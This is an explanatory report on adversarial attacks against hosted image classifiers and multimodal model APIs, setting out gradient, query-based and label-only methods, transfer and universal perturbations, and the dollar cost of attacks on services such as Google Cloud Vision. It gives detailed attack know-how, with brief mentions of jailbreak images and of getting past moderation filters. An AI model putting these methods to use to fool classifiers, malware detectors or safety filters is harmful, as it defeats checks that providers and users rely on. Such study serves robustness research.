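# Adversarial attacks on commercial model APIs: the cost of optimising each input, and attacks that avoid it

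## What does a hosted model show an attacker, and what does it hide?

An adversarial attack is a deliberate and usually small change to a machine-learning model's input that makes the model give a wrong output. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. An altered photograph, for example, may look the same as the original to a person, but an image classifier assigns it to the wrong class. Researchers demonstrated such attacks against linear spam filters in 2004, according to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025). In 2013, two groups independently found that following the model's gradient was an effective way to make adversarial examples for neural networks.

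Both groups had a copy of the model, which most customers of a commercial model do not. The company keeps the model on its own servers and sells access through an API (application programming interface). A customer sends text or an image to the API and gets an answer back. One input and its answer make up a query, and the model under attack is called the victim model.

Researchers disagree about how practical it still is for an attacker to tailor a separate change to each input under these conditions. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, call it "computationally prohibitive or impractical" in real-world settings. (An MLLM, or multimodal large language model, accepts images or sound as well as text.) But Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries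 and Information*, had already done it against a live Google service. They disagree partly because "impractical" can refer to more than one kind of difficulty.

### The problem for one input

Write x for the input, y for the correct answer and δ for the perturbation, the change that the attacker adds. The loss L is the number that training pushes down. It is high when the model's output is far from y. The attacker leaves the model as it is and looks for the δ that

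maximises L(x + δ, y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

The bound ε keeps the change small. Lu and colleagues, for example, set it to 16/255, so no colour value changes by more than 16 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. An attack in this form is untargeted, because any wrong output counts as a success. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks one wrong output y′ and minimises L(x + δ, y′) instead.

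With white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights, the attacker can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives for every pixel value the direction and rate at which the loss changes. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step attack:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

Each pixel value goes up by the full ε if raising it raises the loss, and down by ε if lowering it does.

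A linear model shows why such small changes add up. Suppose the model's score for the wrong answer is a weighted sum w·x over n pixel values. A perturbation δ adds w·δ to that score. Setting δ = ε · sign(w) makes every term positive, so the score grows by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With ε = 0.007 and weights of size 0.01, the score rises by about 10.5, enough in a logistic classifier to raise a probability of 1% above 99%. Random noise of the same size typically shifts the score by only about 0.03, because the positive and negative terms mostly cancel. The attack's strength therefore comes almost entirely from knowing the signs of the 150,528 weights, which an attacker who has the weights can read directly.

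Computing the derivatives takes little computation, because backpropagation, the routine that also trains the network, yields all of them in one forward pass and one backward pass. Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, to change the label that the image classifier GoogLeNet gave to a photograph. In a simpler test, a logistic classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% before the attack and 99% after it. That test allowed ε = 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white, though people could still read the digits.

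Deep networks are only roughly linear, so a single step often misses. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, describe the usual remedy, which is to take many smaller steps of size α and recompute the gradient each time:

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y))).

The clip operation keeps every pixel value within ε of its value in the original image. The attack typically runs for about forty steps, and the targeted version almost always reaches its target if given enough steps. Most researchers start from a random point within the bound and call the method projected gradient descent. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) reports that runs from different random starts often end in solutions of similar quality, which suggests that the attacker does not need a lucky starting point.

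However, the gradient depends on the input x, so each new photograph needs a new calculation. This makes the method a per-input attack, also called "instance-specific" or "sample-wise".

### What comes back from a query

An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, and services differ a good deal in how much their outputs reveal. Ilyas and colleagues illustrated the range with commercial services of the time. The most informative APIs return a probability for every class. Clarifai's detector of unsuitable images had two classes, so one number gave the attacker the whole distribution. Google Cloud Vision could recognise several thousand labels but returned at most ten per image, each with a "confidence score", and the scores did not sum to one. Google Photos labelled pictures but gave no scores.

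A score changes when the image changes slightly, so an attacker can compare the scores of two nearly identical images and infer which direction of change raises the score. Attackers can use this to estimate a gradient without the model's weights. A label changes only when the image crosses a boundary between classes, so most small changes don't affect the output the attacker sees. NIST calls attacks that use scores (score access) "score-based" and attacks that use only the final label (label-only access) "decision-based".

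Some commercial APIs still return confidence scores. AWS's *DetectLabels*, the reference page for Amazon's image-labelling service, describes a response of up to 1,000 labels, each with a confidence value. By default the service drops labels below 55%, but the customer can change this threshold. In the page's sample response, "lighthouse" scores 98.4629, and four decimal places are enough to show very small changes in the score. The service also returns the version number of its labelling model, so a customer can tell when Amazon replaces it.

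An attacker can judge from a language model's text whether an attack succeeded, but the text doesn't directly provide a numerical score. Some APIs can also return log probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to tokens, the word fragments it writes). According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a caller may request them for up to 20 candidate tokens at each position, though support for parameters differs between models, particularly newer reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user reported receiving up to five candidates per position from GPT-5.1 but server errors from GPT-5.2 when asking for two or more. Another quoted an error message stating that log probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". In a later post, a user reported that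 GPT-5.4 had started to return all 20. These are customers' observations of a changing service, and an attacker has to check the level of access for each model. Without log probabilities, a chat model offers what this report calls label-only access, meaning that the attacker sees only the final text.

### What stays on the server

None of these interfaces returns weights or gradients. There are also three things between the attacker's input and the model, hidden to different degrees.

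Preprocessing can disrupt an adversarial perturbation, which is a precise pattern of pixel values, because resizing an image blends neighbouring pixels. Kurakin and colleagues note that even rounding pixels to 8 bits sometimes defeats an attack that seeks the smallest possible change. Providers now publish much of what they do to images, to help customers who need accurate coordinates. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives code for calculating the exact size to which Claude reduces an image. On the standard tier, a 1920 × 1080 screenshot becomes 1456 × 819, and padding then extends the right and bottom edges to a multiple of 28 pixels. Format conversion and orientation correction also take place. OpenAI publishes resizing rules for each family of models, and they differ widely. By default, GPT-6 Astra keeps an image at its original size unless a side exceeds 65,535 pixels, whereas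 older models shrink images at much smaller sizes. The size at which an image enters the model is therefore public, but the model's internal processing of it is not.

The system prompt, a standing instruction that accompanies the user's message, can also be hidden. OpenAI's reference describes it as something the model should follow whatever the user writes. An attacker who buys API access writes this prompt, but one who targets a shop's chatbot built on the same model doesn't know what the shop wrote. An image that worked through the API may therefore be processed with quite different text in the chatbot.

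Filters check both the model's input and its output. OpenAI's API lets a developer attach a separate moderation model that scores or blocks both, and OpenAI says its system blocks CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs. When a filter blocks a request, the attacker learns that the filter fired but can't measure the victim model's loss. An attack therefore has to get past the filters as well as fool the model.

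Studies also define success differently, and the attack success rate is the share of attempts that meet a study's own definition. Ilyas and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the classifier output the chosen class. Lu and colleagues compare what a model writes about the perturbed image with what it writes about the target image, and suggest using a language model or a keyword search to judge the result. Success rates from these two kinds of study are not comparable.

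### Two costs that are easy to confuse

An attacker who optimises by querying the victim spends money and time on every query, and the provider can count the queries and slow them down. Amazon's labelling service, for instance, returns an error when a customer exceeds the permitted rate. Optimising N images at q queries each takes N × q queries.

An attacker can compute gradients on a surrogate, a model that the attacker can run and differentiate, and then send the finished image to the victim in the hope that it works there too. If it does, the attack is said to transfer. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) presents one such attack, IAU-FOA, for an attacker who can run only open models. With public surrogates, the optimisation sends no queries to the victim, so the provider has none to count until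 the finished image arrives. The attacker must still repeat the computation for each image.

The per-input attacks that Lu and colleagues compare with their own already run on surrogates. Their complaint about "computationally expensive re-optimization" for every new image is therefore about computation, and isn't evidence that an attacker would need too many queries. Kurakin and colleagues wrote in 2018 that optimising directly on the victim generally takes longer per example than using a substitute model. But it avoids the one-time work of training the substitute, so it may be the better choice for an attacker who needs only a few examples. They meant substitutes that the attacker trains, sometimes on the victim's own answers, which still requires some queries. Public pre-trained models have since made training a substitute unnecessary for many image attacks.

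A universal perturbation is a single δ meant to work on many inputs, including unseen ones, so the attacker doesn't have to optimise a new one for each input. Suppose that optimising a perturbation takes 300 steps on three surrogate models. Ten thousand separate perturbations then take nine million forward and backward passes. One shared perturbation takes 900, or some multiple of 900 if every step averages over several images, and the attacker can apply it to another photograph by simply adding it. The drawback is that a shared perturbation cannot exploit the details of any particular image.

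Where the attacker computes the perturbation and how many inputs it serves are independent choices, which gives four combinations.

| | Optimised on the victim | Optimised on a surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| **Per-input** | Ilyas and colleagues query Google Cloud Vision repeatedly to alter one photograph. | IAU-FOA computes a new perturbation for each image on open models, then sends the image to a closed one. |
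| **Universal** | Researchers find one evasion that works across many files on Cylance's malware detector, a case that NIST lists. | Lu and colleagues compute one perturbation on open image encoders and add it to any photograph they send to a commercial model. |

An attack that transfers but isn't universal avoids querying the victim but still needs a computation for every input, while one that is universal but doesn't transfer needs only one perturbation but must query the victim to build it. An attacker who wants to avoid both the queries and the repeated computation needs a perturbation that is universal and transfers. Lu and colleagues' formal objective combines these two properties. They look for a single δ that brings the victim's response to x + δ as close as possible to its response to a target image, averaged over arbitrary images x (universality) and over unknown victim models (transfer).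 The attacker cannot compute either average, so the actual optimisation approximates them with a small set of source images and a handful of public encoders.

Papers on these attacks use the word "universal" in different senses. *LAMP* (2026) uses it for a perturbation that is learned on one source model and then added to any test image. It notes that an earlier jailbreak attack (one that gets a model to produce harmful text) was called universal because each altered image drew out many kinds of harmful answer. That attack still optimised every image individually, so it belongs in the top row of the table.

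## How can an attack be optimised without the gradient?

Query-based attacks replace the gradient with many comparisons between the victim model's outputs for slightly different inputs. Researchers usually develop these attacks on open image classifiers that run on their own computers, and let the attack see only the outputs, as it would through an API. Queries are then free, and the researchers can count how many the attack needed. Most researchers test on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes.

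### Measuring the slope one pixel value at a time

The most direct method is to raise one pixel value slightly, lower it slightly and compare the scores. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, estimated each component of the gradient as

ĝᵢ = [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h.

Here f is the attacker's loss, calculated from the returned scores, and eᵢ is a pattern with a 1 at pixel value i and 0 everywhere else. The step h was 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error of this method, called finite differences, shrinks with the square of h. The loss used log probabilities because a well-trained classifier often gives nearly all the probability to one class, and the logarithm reduces that class's dominance.

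Each pixel value takes two queries, so one full gradient takes 2d queries for an image with d pixel values. That is 301,056 queries for the 224 × 224 colour image of the previous section, where d = 150,528. A forty-step attack would need about 12 million queries, whereas an attacker with the weights needs forty forward and backward passes. The small step h is also a problem on a hosted service, because an ordinary 8-bit image can't record a change smaller than 1/255, about forty times h. An attacker who uploads such files has to take larger steps and accept a cruder estimate.

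Chen and colleagues therefore avoided measuring the full gradient. They picked 128 pixel values at random, used 256 queries to test them, updated those values at once and picked another 128. They also reduced the number of values to search. The largest model they attacked took images of 299 × 299 pixels, or 268,203 values, but they optimised a 32 × 32 grid of colour values, or 3,072 numbers, and enlarged it smoothly to the size of the image. A grid this coarse may contain no perturbation that works, and a targeted attack on a photograph of a bagel failed at this size. They then moved to a 64 × 64 grid, kept what the coarse search had found, and concentrated their queries on the regions it had changed most.

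### Measuring many pixel values at once

Ilyas and colleagues needed far fewer queries because they changed every pixel value at the same time. They used natural evolution strategies, a general technique for optimising without derivatives. The attacker draws n random patterns u₁ to uₙ, in which every value comes from a normal distribution, and both adds each pattern to the image and subtracts it:

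ĝ = (1 / 2nσ) · Σᵢ [F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ.

F is the probability of the target class, and σ, set to 0.001, keeps the patterns faint. The difference in square brackets measures how steeply F rises along the pattern uᵢ, so a pattern that points partly along the gradient gets a positive weight in the sum, and one that points against it gets a negative weight. Averaging over many patterns tends to cancel the parts unrelated to the gradient.

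A finite difference at one pixel measures the gradient almost exactly, but only for that pixel. Each random pattern gives a little information about all the pixels mixed together, so the attacker can stop after a few patterns and accept a very noisy estimate. When the number of patterns, n, is much smaller than the number of pixel values, d, the cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient (1 for the same direction, 0 for directions at right angles) is roughly √(n/d). Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries per estimate, two for each of 25 patterns. With 268,203 pixel values, that gives a cosine similarity of about 0.01.

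Such a poor estimate is still useful because the errors differ from step to step while the gradient changes more slowly. Ilyas and colleagues also used momentum, which averages the noise by carrying part of each earlier estimate into the next step. Their targeted attacks succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 images at ε = 0.05, with a median of 11,550 queries (231 steps of 50 queries each). This is about 2% of the queries needed to estimate one full gradient by finite differences on images of that size.

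### Keeping whatever works

An attacker can also optimise an input without estimating the gradient. In random search, the attacker makes a random change, queries the model once, and keeps the change only if the loss improved. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) showed that this procedure works well if the random changes have the right shape.

The attack begins by adding vertical stripes one pixel wide, raising or lowering each colour channel in a stripe by the full ε. The attacker then repeatedly picks a square at a random position and sets the change in each colour channel to +ε or −ε across the whole square. The squares start at 5% of the image's area and shrink on a fixed schedule, much as a gradient attack reduces its step size. The search stops as soon as the model mislabels the image.

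The squares suit convolutional networks, which many image classifiers use. These networks begin by passing small filters over the image, each responding to one small patch of neighbouring pixels at a time. A uniform change across a whole patch can shift a filter's output much more than scattered changes, which reach only a few pixels of any one patch. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that, of all shapes with a given area, a square (or the shape closest to one) contains the most complete patches.

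They also compared three versions of the attack on 1,000 images, using the classifier ResNet-50 and ε = 0.05. Changing scattered pixels with independent signs took 401 queries on average. Grouping the pixels into squares reduced this to 153, and giving each colour one sign throughout the square reduced it to 73. All three versions succeeded on every image. On another network, VGG-16, the median was a single query, so the stripes alone were enough for at least half of the images. These attacks were untargeted, so the numbers can't be compared directly with the 11,550 queries that Ilyas and colleagues needed to produce a chosen wrong class.

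Random search can outperform gradient-based attacks even when the attacker has the model's weights. Some defences make a model's gradient uninformative without making the model much harder to fool, which is called gradient masking. On one classifier of handwritten digits, projected gradient descent with 100 random restarts left accuracy at 36.0%. Square Attack, a random search method, reduced it to 2.4% in one run of at most 10,000 queries.

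### What a label reveals

With label-only access, the attacker learns much less from each query. A yes-or-no test, such as whether the label is still correct, gives at most one bit of information on average, and gives that much only when both answers are equally likely. If the attacker is already 99% sure that the label won't change, the test gives about 0.08 bits on average. A percentage printed to four decimal places can take a million values, so it could carry up to 20 bits, though much of that may not help the attacker. A label from 1,000 classes could carry about 10 bits, but an untargeted attack uses only whether the label is wrong.

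The useful queries are therefore those near the decision boundary, the surface in the space of all images where the label changes. Ilyas and colleagues used this to estimate scores from labels. They started from a picture of the target class, so that the returned labels already included the target, and moved it gradually towards the original photograph. At each point, they tested 50 copies of the image with faint random noise added and counted how often the target label was returned. Noise often changes the label of an image near the boundary but not of one well inside the target class, so the count works as a rough score.

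This procedure multiplies the number of queries. An estimate that takes 50 queries when the score is visible takes 2,500 with 50 noisy copies of each image. When Ilyas and colleagues could see the top label and its score, the median targeted attack took 49,624 queries and 93.6% succeeded. When they could see only the label, the median was 2.7 million queries and 90% of 100 attempts succeeded. The median rose by a factor of about 54, close to the 50 expected from the noisy copies.

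### Following the decision boundary

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, made much better use of each label. Their attack starts from an image that the model already gets wrong and brings it closer to the original while the label stays wrong. It repeats four steps:

1. Find a misclassified image. For an untargeted attack, the attacker blends more and more random noise into the original until the label changes. For a targeted attack, any picture of the target class will do.
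2. Move to the decision boundary by binary search. The attacker tests the point halfway between the original and the misclassified image, keeps the half in which the label changes, and repeats. Each query halves the remaining distance.
3. Estimate the boundary's normal, the direction at right angles to it. The attacker tests many small random steps from the boundary point and records which ones lead to a wrong label.
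4. Move along this direction, further into the region of wrong labels, and return to step 2 from the new point.

The estimate in step 3 is

v = (1/B) · Σ φ(x + δu_b) · u_b,

where u₁ to u_B are random directions of length 1, δ is a small distance (here a number, unlike the perturbation δ), and φ is +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right. The formula resembles the one for evolution strategies, except that each direction now has a weight of plus or minus one instead of a measured slope. At the boundary, roughly half of the steps land on each side, so each answer is worth nearly a full bit. Chen and colleagues started with B = 100 and increased it in later rounds to reduce the noise.

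The binary search has to be very precise, because in a space with 150,528 dimensions, a random step runs almost entirely along the boundary rather than across it. If the starting point is even slightly too far to one side, nearly every test gives the same answer and the attacker learns almost nothing. With the tolerance that Chen and colleagues set for attacks that limit the change to each pixel, the search takes about 35 queries per round on an image of this size.

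They attacked ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet photographs and measured each perturbation by its largest change to any pixel value. For untargeted attacks, the median was 0.057 after 1,000 queries and 0.017 after 5,000. For targeted attacks, it was still 0.219 after 5,000 queries and 0.091 after 20,000, well above the usual bound of 0.05. Targeted attacks therefore need many more queries than untargeted ones, which matters because the fastest label-only results below are all untargeted.

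### Searching over signs

*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) drops the estimate of the normal. When the bound applies to each pixel value separately, the strongest perturbations usually change every value by the full +ε or −ε. The attacker therefore only needs to find a pattern of plus and minus signs, and can judge each pattern by the smallest ε at which it changes the label.

The search starts with a plus sign at every pixel. The attacker finds the smallest size at which this pattern changes the label, then flips the signs in one block of the image and tests the new pattern at the same size. If the model labels the image correctly, the new pattern is worse, and the attacker discards it after a single query. If the label is still wrong, the new pattern is at least as good, and the attacker uses binary search to find the smallest size at which it works. The blocks start large and halve in size after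 each pass, so the attacker settles the broad arrangement of signs before the details.

Against ResNet-50 at ε = 0.05, this attack succeeded on 99.8% of 1,000 ImageNet photographs within 10,000 queries, with a median of 296. HopSkipJump succeeded on only 19.9% in the same test. This is hard to reconcile with HopSkipJump's original experiment, where the median perturbation was 0.017 after 5,000 queries, so more than half of the attacks met the bound. The gap is too large to be chance, and different settings or implementations probably explain part of it. Comparisons with HopSkipJump may therefore make the newer attacks look better than they are.

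RayS still uses most of its queries on binary searches. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *ADBA*, noticed that the attacker needs to know only which of two patterns is better, not the exact size at which each one works. Their attack flips two neighbouring blocks separately and tests both new patterns at the same size. If only one changes the label, that one is better. If both do, the attacker tries a smaller size, and if neither does, a larger one.

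The best size to test is the median size at which such patterns start to work. Each pattern then has an even chance of changing the label, so each query yields the most information, close to one bit, and the test separates the two patterns half of the time. The attacker needs two tests on average, each with two queries, which gives the four queries per pair that Wang and colleagues report. Binary search would take about twenty queries to locate both sizes to within 0.001.

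### Why a few hundred answers can be enough

A sign pattern for an image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 choices between plus and minus. An attacker would need at least that many yes-or-no answers to learn the best pattern if it were completely arbitrary, but RayS typically succeeded after about 300.

Part of the explanation is that a pattern can work with barely more than half of its signs right. In the linear model from the previous section, with weights of size 0.01 and an ε of 0.05, getting every sign right raises the score for the wrong answer by about 75. With 55% right and 45% wrong, the score still rises by a tenth of that, about 7.5, which is enough to raise a probability of 1% to about 95%. The information-theoretic minimum for this rough match is much lower, at about 1,100 bits, even if the pattern is arbitrary. Deep networks are less linear, but *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial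 Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites similar evidence from an earlier score-based attack, which succeeded more than 70% of the time after recovering the signs of only the largest 20 to 30% of the gradient's components.

Guessing sign patterns at random would still fail, because the number of guesses needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions d. Liu and colleagues calculate that an attacker should draw −ln(p) · e^(Cdζ²) random patterns for at least one to have a cosine similarity of ζ or more with the gradient, where p is the acceptable risk of failure and C is a constant of at least 1. For the 32 × 32 images of the CIFAR-10 dataset, where d = 3,072, an even chance of reaching ζ = 0.1 takes about 1.5 × 10¹³ guesses, even with C = 1. Liu and colleagues present this as a bound for the simplest version of RayS, but it assumes independent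 guesses. RayS keeps each improvement and builds on it, so it needs far fewer guesses.

Their second theorem covers the block-by-block search. Under certain smoothness conditions, the final pattern approaches the signs of the true gradient, falling short by the sum of the errors from picking blocks that aren't the best ones. These errors arise when a block contains pixels that need opposite signs. Flipping the block then corrects some signs and makes others wrong, and a single yes-or-no answer shows only the net effect, so the attacker may discard a flip that was right for nearly half of the block.

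The rest of the explanation is that neighbouring components of an image's gradient tend to resemble each other, so an attacker can treat a group of pixels as one unknown. ZOO's coarse grid, the squares in Square Attack and the blocks in RayS all exploit this. Grouping pixels leaves fewer unknowns to find but also rules out perturbations that might have worked, so ZOO and RayS start with coarse groups and make them finer.

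### Starting from a better guess

RayS and ADBA start from a pattern of plus signs whatever the image, while Liu and colleagues base the starting pattern on the image's statistics. They divide the image into small blocks and use the discrete cosine transform, also the basis of JPEG compression, to express each block as a mixture of patterns from smooth to finely striped. They measure how much the strength of each pattern varies from block to block, generate random noise with the same variation, and convert it into pixels. The signs of this noise form the starting pattern, which takes no queries to compute.

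With this start, the perturbation needed an average size of 0.078 to change the label on ResNet-50, compared with averages of 0.315 to 0.518 for five older ways of starting. The usual bound is 0.05, so the attacker is close to success before the search begins.

Liu and colleagues explain this by classifiers' tendency to be most sensitive to the frequencies at which natural images vary most. They measured how much noise at each frequency raised the model's loss and correlated this with the variation in clean images. For a vision transformer (a classifier that processes an image as a sequence of patches), the correlation was between 0.81 and 0.93. For ResNet-50, it was above 0.9 in the two colour channels but only 0.03 in brightness, even though noise in brightness did the most damage to every model they tested. The correlation therefore doesn't fully explain why the start works on ResNet-50.

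The second change is to flip whole runs of neighbouring pixel values that have the same sign. The starting pattern consists of these runs, and cutting the image into equal parts would break them up. Flipping whole runs reduces about 150,000 unknowns to between 6,000 and 20,000, depending on the block size. Liu and colleagues prove that this takes fewer queries than repeated halving if each region where the gradient keeps the same sign overlaps only a few runs. However, they found that the largest components of the gradient change sign almost every pixel in convolutional networks and about every two pixels in vision transformers. The regions are therefore tiny where the gradient matters most, so the measured success rates are better evidence for the method than the proof.

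Liu and colleagues tested untargeted attacks against ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet photographs at ε = 0.05. The table gives the share of photographs on which the attacks succeeded.

| Attack | 50 queries | 200 queries | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 6% | 17.5% | 20.5% | 21% |
| RayS | 16.5% | 51% | 89.5% | 100% |
| ADBA | 22.5% | 71% | 93.5% | 100% |
| Liu and colleagues | 55% | 75% | 97.5% | 100% |

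The better start matters most when queries are scarce. At 50 queries, the new attack succeeded on 65 more images than ADBA. The difference fell to eight images at 1,000 queries and to zero at 5,000. The new attack uses about 15 queries to choose a block size before it starts, so it had no successes within 10 queries. A version with a fixed block size had a 37% success rate within 10 queries, but Liu and colleagues had picked that size because it gave the best average results.

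Other models are harder to attack successfully. Liu and colleagues attacked a large version of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, using photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings. Their attack succeeded on 39.5% of the photographs with 50 queries and 78.5% with 1,000, while ADBA succeeded on 7.5% and 61%. Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on adversarial examples, reduces the success rates further. Against an ImageNet classifier trained this way, RayS, ADBA and Liu and colleagues' attack each succeeded on 44% to 51% of images within 1,000 queries.

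But adversarially trained models are also hard to attack with the weights. Chen and Gu gave RayS up to 40,000 queries against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier and reduced its accuracy from 87.4% to 54.0%. Projected gradient descent with full access to the model reduced it to 50.6%. Hiding everything except the label made the attack much slower but prevented few of the errors that an attacker with the weights could cause.

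Attacks still need fewer queries when scores are available. On ResNet-50 at ε = 0.05, Square Attack averaged 73 queries with scores. With labels only, RayS averaged 574 in Chen and Gu's test, and the attack by Liu and colleagues averaged 180 with a limit of 5,000. These averages are reasonably comparable because nearly every attack succeeded, but the ratios are approximate because the researchers used different photographs.

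### The search begins again for the next input

All of these attacks optimise each input separately. Their results depend on where the image lies relative to the model's decision boundaries. This is true of the slopes that ZOO and evolution strategies measure, the squares that random search keeps, the boundary point that HopSkipJump reaches, and the signs that RayS and ADBA settle on. Another photograph lies somewhere else, so the attacker starts again. At an average of 180 queries per photograph, attacking 10,000 photographs takes 1.8 million queries.

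An attacker can reuse only general settings from one image to the next, such as the schedule for shrinking the squares or the step size for the gradient estimates. Liu and colleagues suggest finding the block size on a few images and keeping it for the rest, which saves the 15 queries of preparation on each later image. The search for the signs still has to start again for each image.

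## What does attacking one input cost on a real image service?

Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022), in *Do Not Overestimate Black-box Attacks*, put the price of querying a commercial image service such as Google Cloud Vision at around $1 per 1,000 requests, and the response time at 0.5 to 2 seconds per request.

At these rates, measuring one full gradient by finite differences costs $301, because a 224 × 224 colour image requires 301,056 queries. Sending them one after another takes between 1.7 and 7 days. Each gradient is used for one step on one image, so a forty-step attack would cost about $12,000 and take between 70 and 279 days. Repeating it on 1,000 photographs would cost $12 million.

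The search methods in the previous section are far cheaper. The table shows what they would cost at the same rates, based on query counts that researchers measured on open classifiers.

| Attack | Queries per image | Price per image | Time per image, one query at a time | Price for 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, label only (Ilyas and colleagues) | 2.7 million (median) | $2,700 | 16 to 63 days | $2.7 million |
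| Targeted, top label and its score (Ilyas and colleagues) | 49,624 (median) | $50 | 7 to 28 hours | $50,000 |
| Targeted, all scores (Ilyas and colleagues) | 11,550 (median) | $12 | 1.6 to 6.4 hours | $12,000 |
| Untargeted, label only (RayS) | 574 (mean) | $0.57 | 5 to 19 minutes | $570 |
| Untargeted, label only (Liu and colleagues) | 180 (mean) | $0.18 | 1.5 to 6 minutes | $180 |
| Untargeted, all scores (Square Attack) | 73 (mean) | $0.07 | 0.6 to 2.4 minutes | $73 |

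An attacker pays between $12 and $2,700 per image to get one particular wrong label, depending on what the service returns, but less than a dollar if any wrong label will do.

The totals for 1,000 images are too low for the targeted attacks because they multiply a median. Difficult images pull the average above the median, and failures cost even more. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (Juuti, Atli and Asokan, 2019) reports that Ilyas and colleagues allowed one million queries per image when the attacker could see the top label and its score. That attack failed on 6.4% of images. At that rate, 1,000 images would produce 64 failures, which would cost $64,000 if they all ran to the limit, more than the $50,000 in the table.

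Sending queries in parallel saves time but not money. Typical commercial services charge $0.30 to $1.50 per 1,000 requests and limit users to between 120 and 1,800 requests a minute, according to *Transferability of White-box Perturbations* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024). At 1,800 a minute, the finite-difference gradient takes less than three hours, because its measurements don't depend on each other. Evolution strategies allow 50 queries at once, but the attacker has to wait for all 50 answers before taking the next step. The 231 steps of a typical attack then take about six to eight minutes.

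Random search is harder to speed up on one image because each change builds on the last. But an attacker with many images can process them in parallel without changing the attack, which Wu and colleagues call "horizontal distribution". At 180 queries each, 1,000 photographs take 100 minutes under the highest of these rate limits and 25 hours under the lowest.

### What laboratory tests leave out

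These prices assume that an attack needs as many queries on a hosted service as on the researchers' own computers. Wu and colleagues argue that it usually needs more, because laboratory tests give the attacker help that a real service doesn't.

Most tests resize the photograph to the model's input size before adding the perturbation, so the attacker has fewer pixel values to search and every change reaches the model intact. Customers of a hosted service usually upload a photograph larger than the model's input size. The service then shrinks it, which blends or discards part of the perturbation.

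Laboratory tests also tend to skip image encoding. Customers often send JPEG files to save bandwidth, and JPEG compression discards fine detail, including some of the attacker's changes. Some attack code also produces pixel values that an ordinary image file can't store. Wu and colleagues found that the Bandits attack, which estimates gradients and reuses information from earlier steps, doesn't keep pixel values between 0 and 255. PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, accepts negative pixel values without an error.

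Convenience explains much of this. PyTorch expects a batch of images to have the same dimensions, so researchers resize them at the start. A local model can answer more than 100 queries a second for free, whereas testing 1,000 images with 1,000 queries each on a commercial service would cost about $1,000.

Wu and colleagues measured the effect on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class. They ran three untargeted attacks, with ε set to 0.05 and a limit of 1,000 queries per image, both on local models and through an API that encoded and resized each image after the attacker had changed it. SimBA, which adds or subtracts one pattern at a time, succeeded on only about 5% of images in either setting, too few to show much about the difference between them. Square Attack succeeded less often through the API and needed more queries. This may be partly because shrinking a large photograph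 blends or drops many of the attack's one-pixel stripes.

Bandits also did much worse through the API, which Wu and colleagues attribute to how the service shrinks images. Bilinear interpolation, in its simplest form, calculates each new pixel from four old ones. Shrinking a 1,000 × 1,000 photograph to 224 × 224 therefore uses at most 200,704 of its million pixels. The other 80% have no effect on the model's output, so an attacker measures a gradient of zero there.

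Wu and colleagues describe these as attacks on cloud APIs, but they name no commercial service in their results. The service they describe is DeepAPI, an open-source server they built. It runs VGG16, ResNet-50 and Inception v3, which are public classifiers also used in laboratory studies. The experiment is therefore good evidence that encoding and resizing hinder older attacks, but it doesn't measure how well Google's or Amazon's own models resist them.

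An attacker can also avoid some of these difficulties. Shrinking the photograph before the attack means the service resizes it less, and uploading a PNG, if the service accepts one, avoids losses from JPEG compression. Shrinking doesn't help an attacker who needs the final image at full resolution.

### Query counts on commercial services

In December 2017, Ilyas and colleagues attacked Google Cloud Vision using a photograph of two skiers. The often-repeated figure of 20,000 queries for this attack is an estimate by Juuti and colleagues, based on about 170 gradient steps for one image. They estimated that the attack would cost about $26 at 2019 prices.

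Juuti and colleagues then attacked the same photograph, aiming for the label "Canidae", the dog family. They started from an image that Google already gave this label and gradually made it more like the photograph of the skiers, using gradients from public classifiers to keep the label from changing. In May 2019 this took about 500 queries on average, or $0.60, with ε = 0.10. Most of the saving came from the public classifiers, which replaced thousands of queries to Google's model.

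Google had also changed its model in the meantime. By March 2019, the image that Ilyas and colleagues published no longer fooled the service. Juuti and colleagues needed about 400 queries at ε = 0.05 in January 2019, but by May they needed more queries and twice the perturbation. An attacker may therefore have to optimise an image again after a model update.

Their results also show how much harder a real service can be to attack. On four open classifiers, successful attacks of the same kind needed a median of only 8 to 14 queries. Juuti and colleagues point out that Google trained its model on private data and used different labels from the surrogates, so the surrogates' gradients were less useful. The comparison isn't exact, because it rests on one photograph and their modified procedure for Google required at least 40 queries per attempt.

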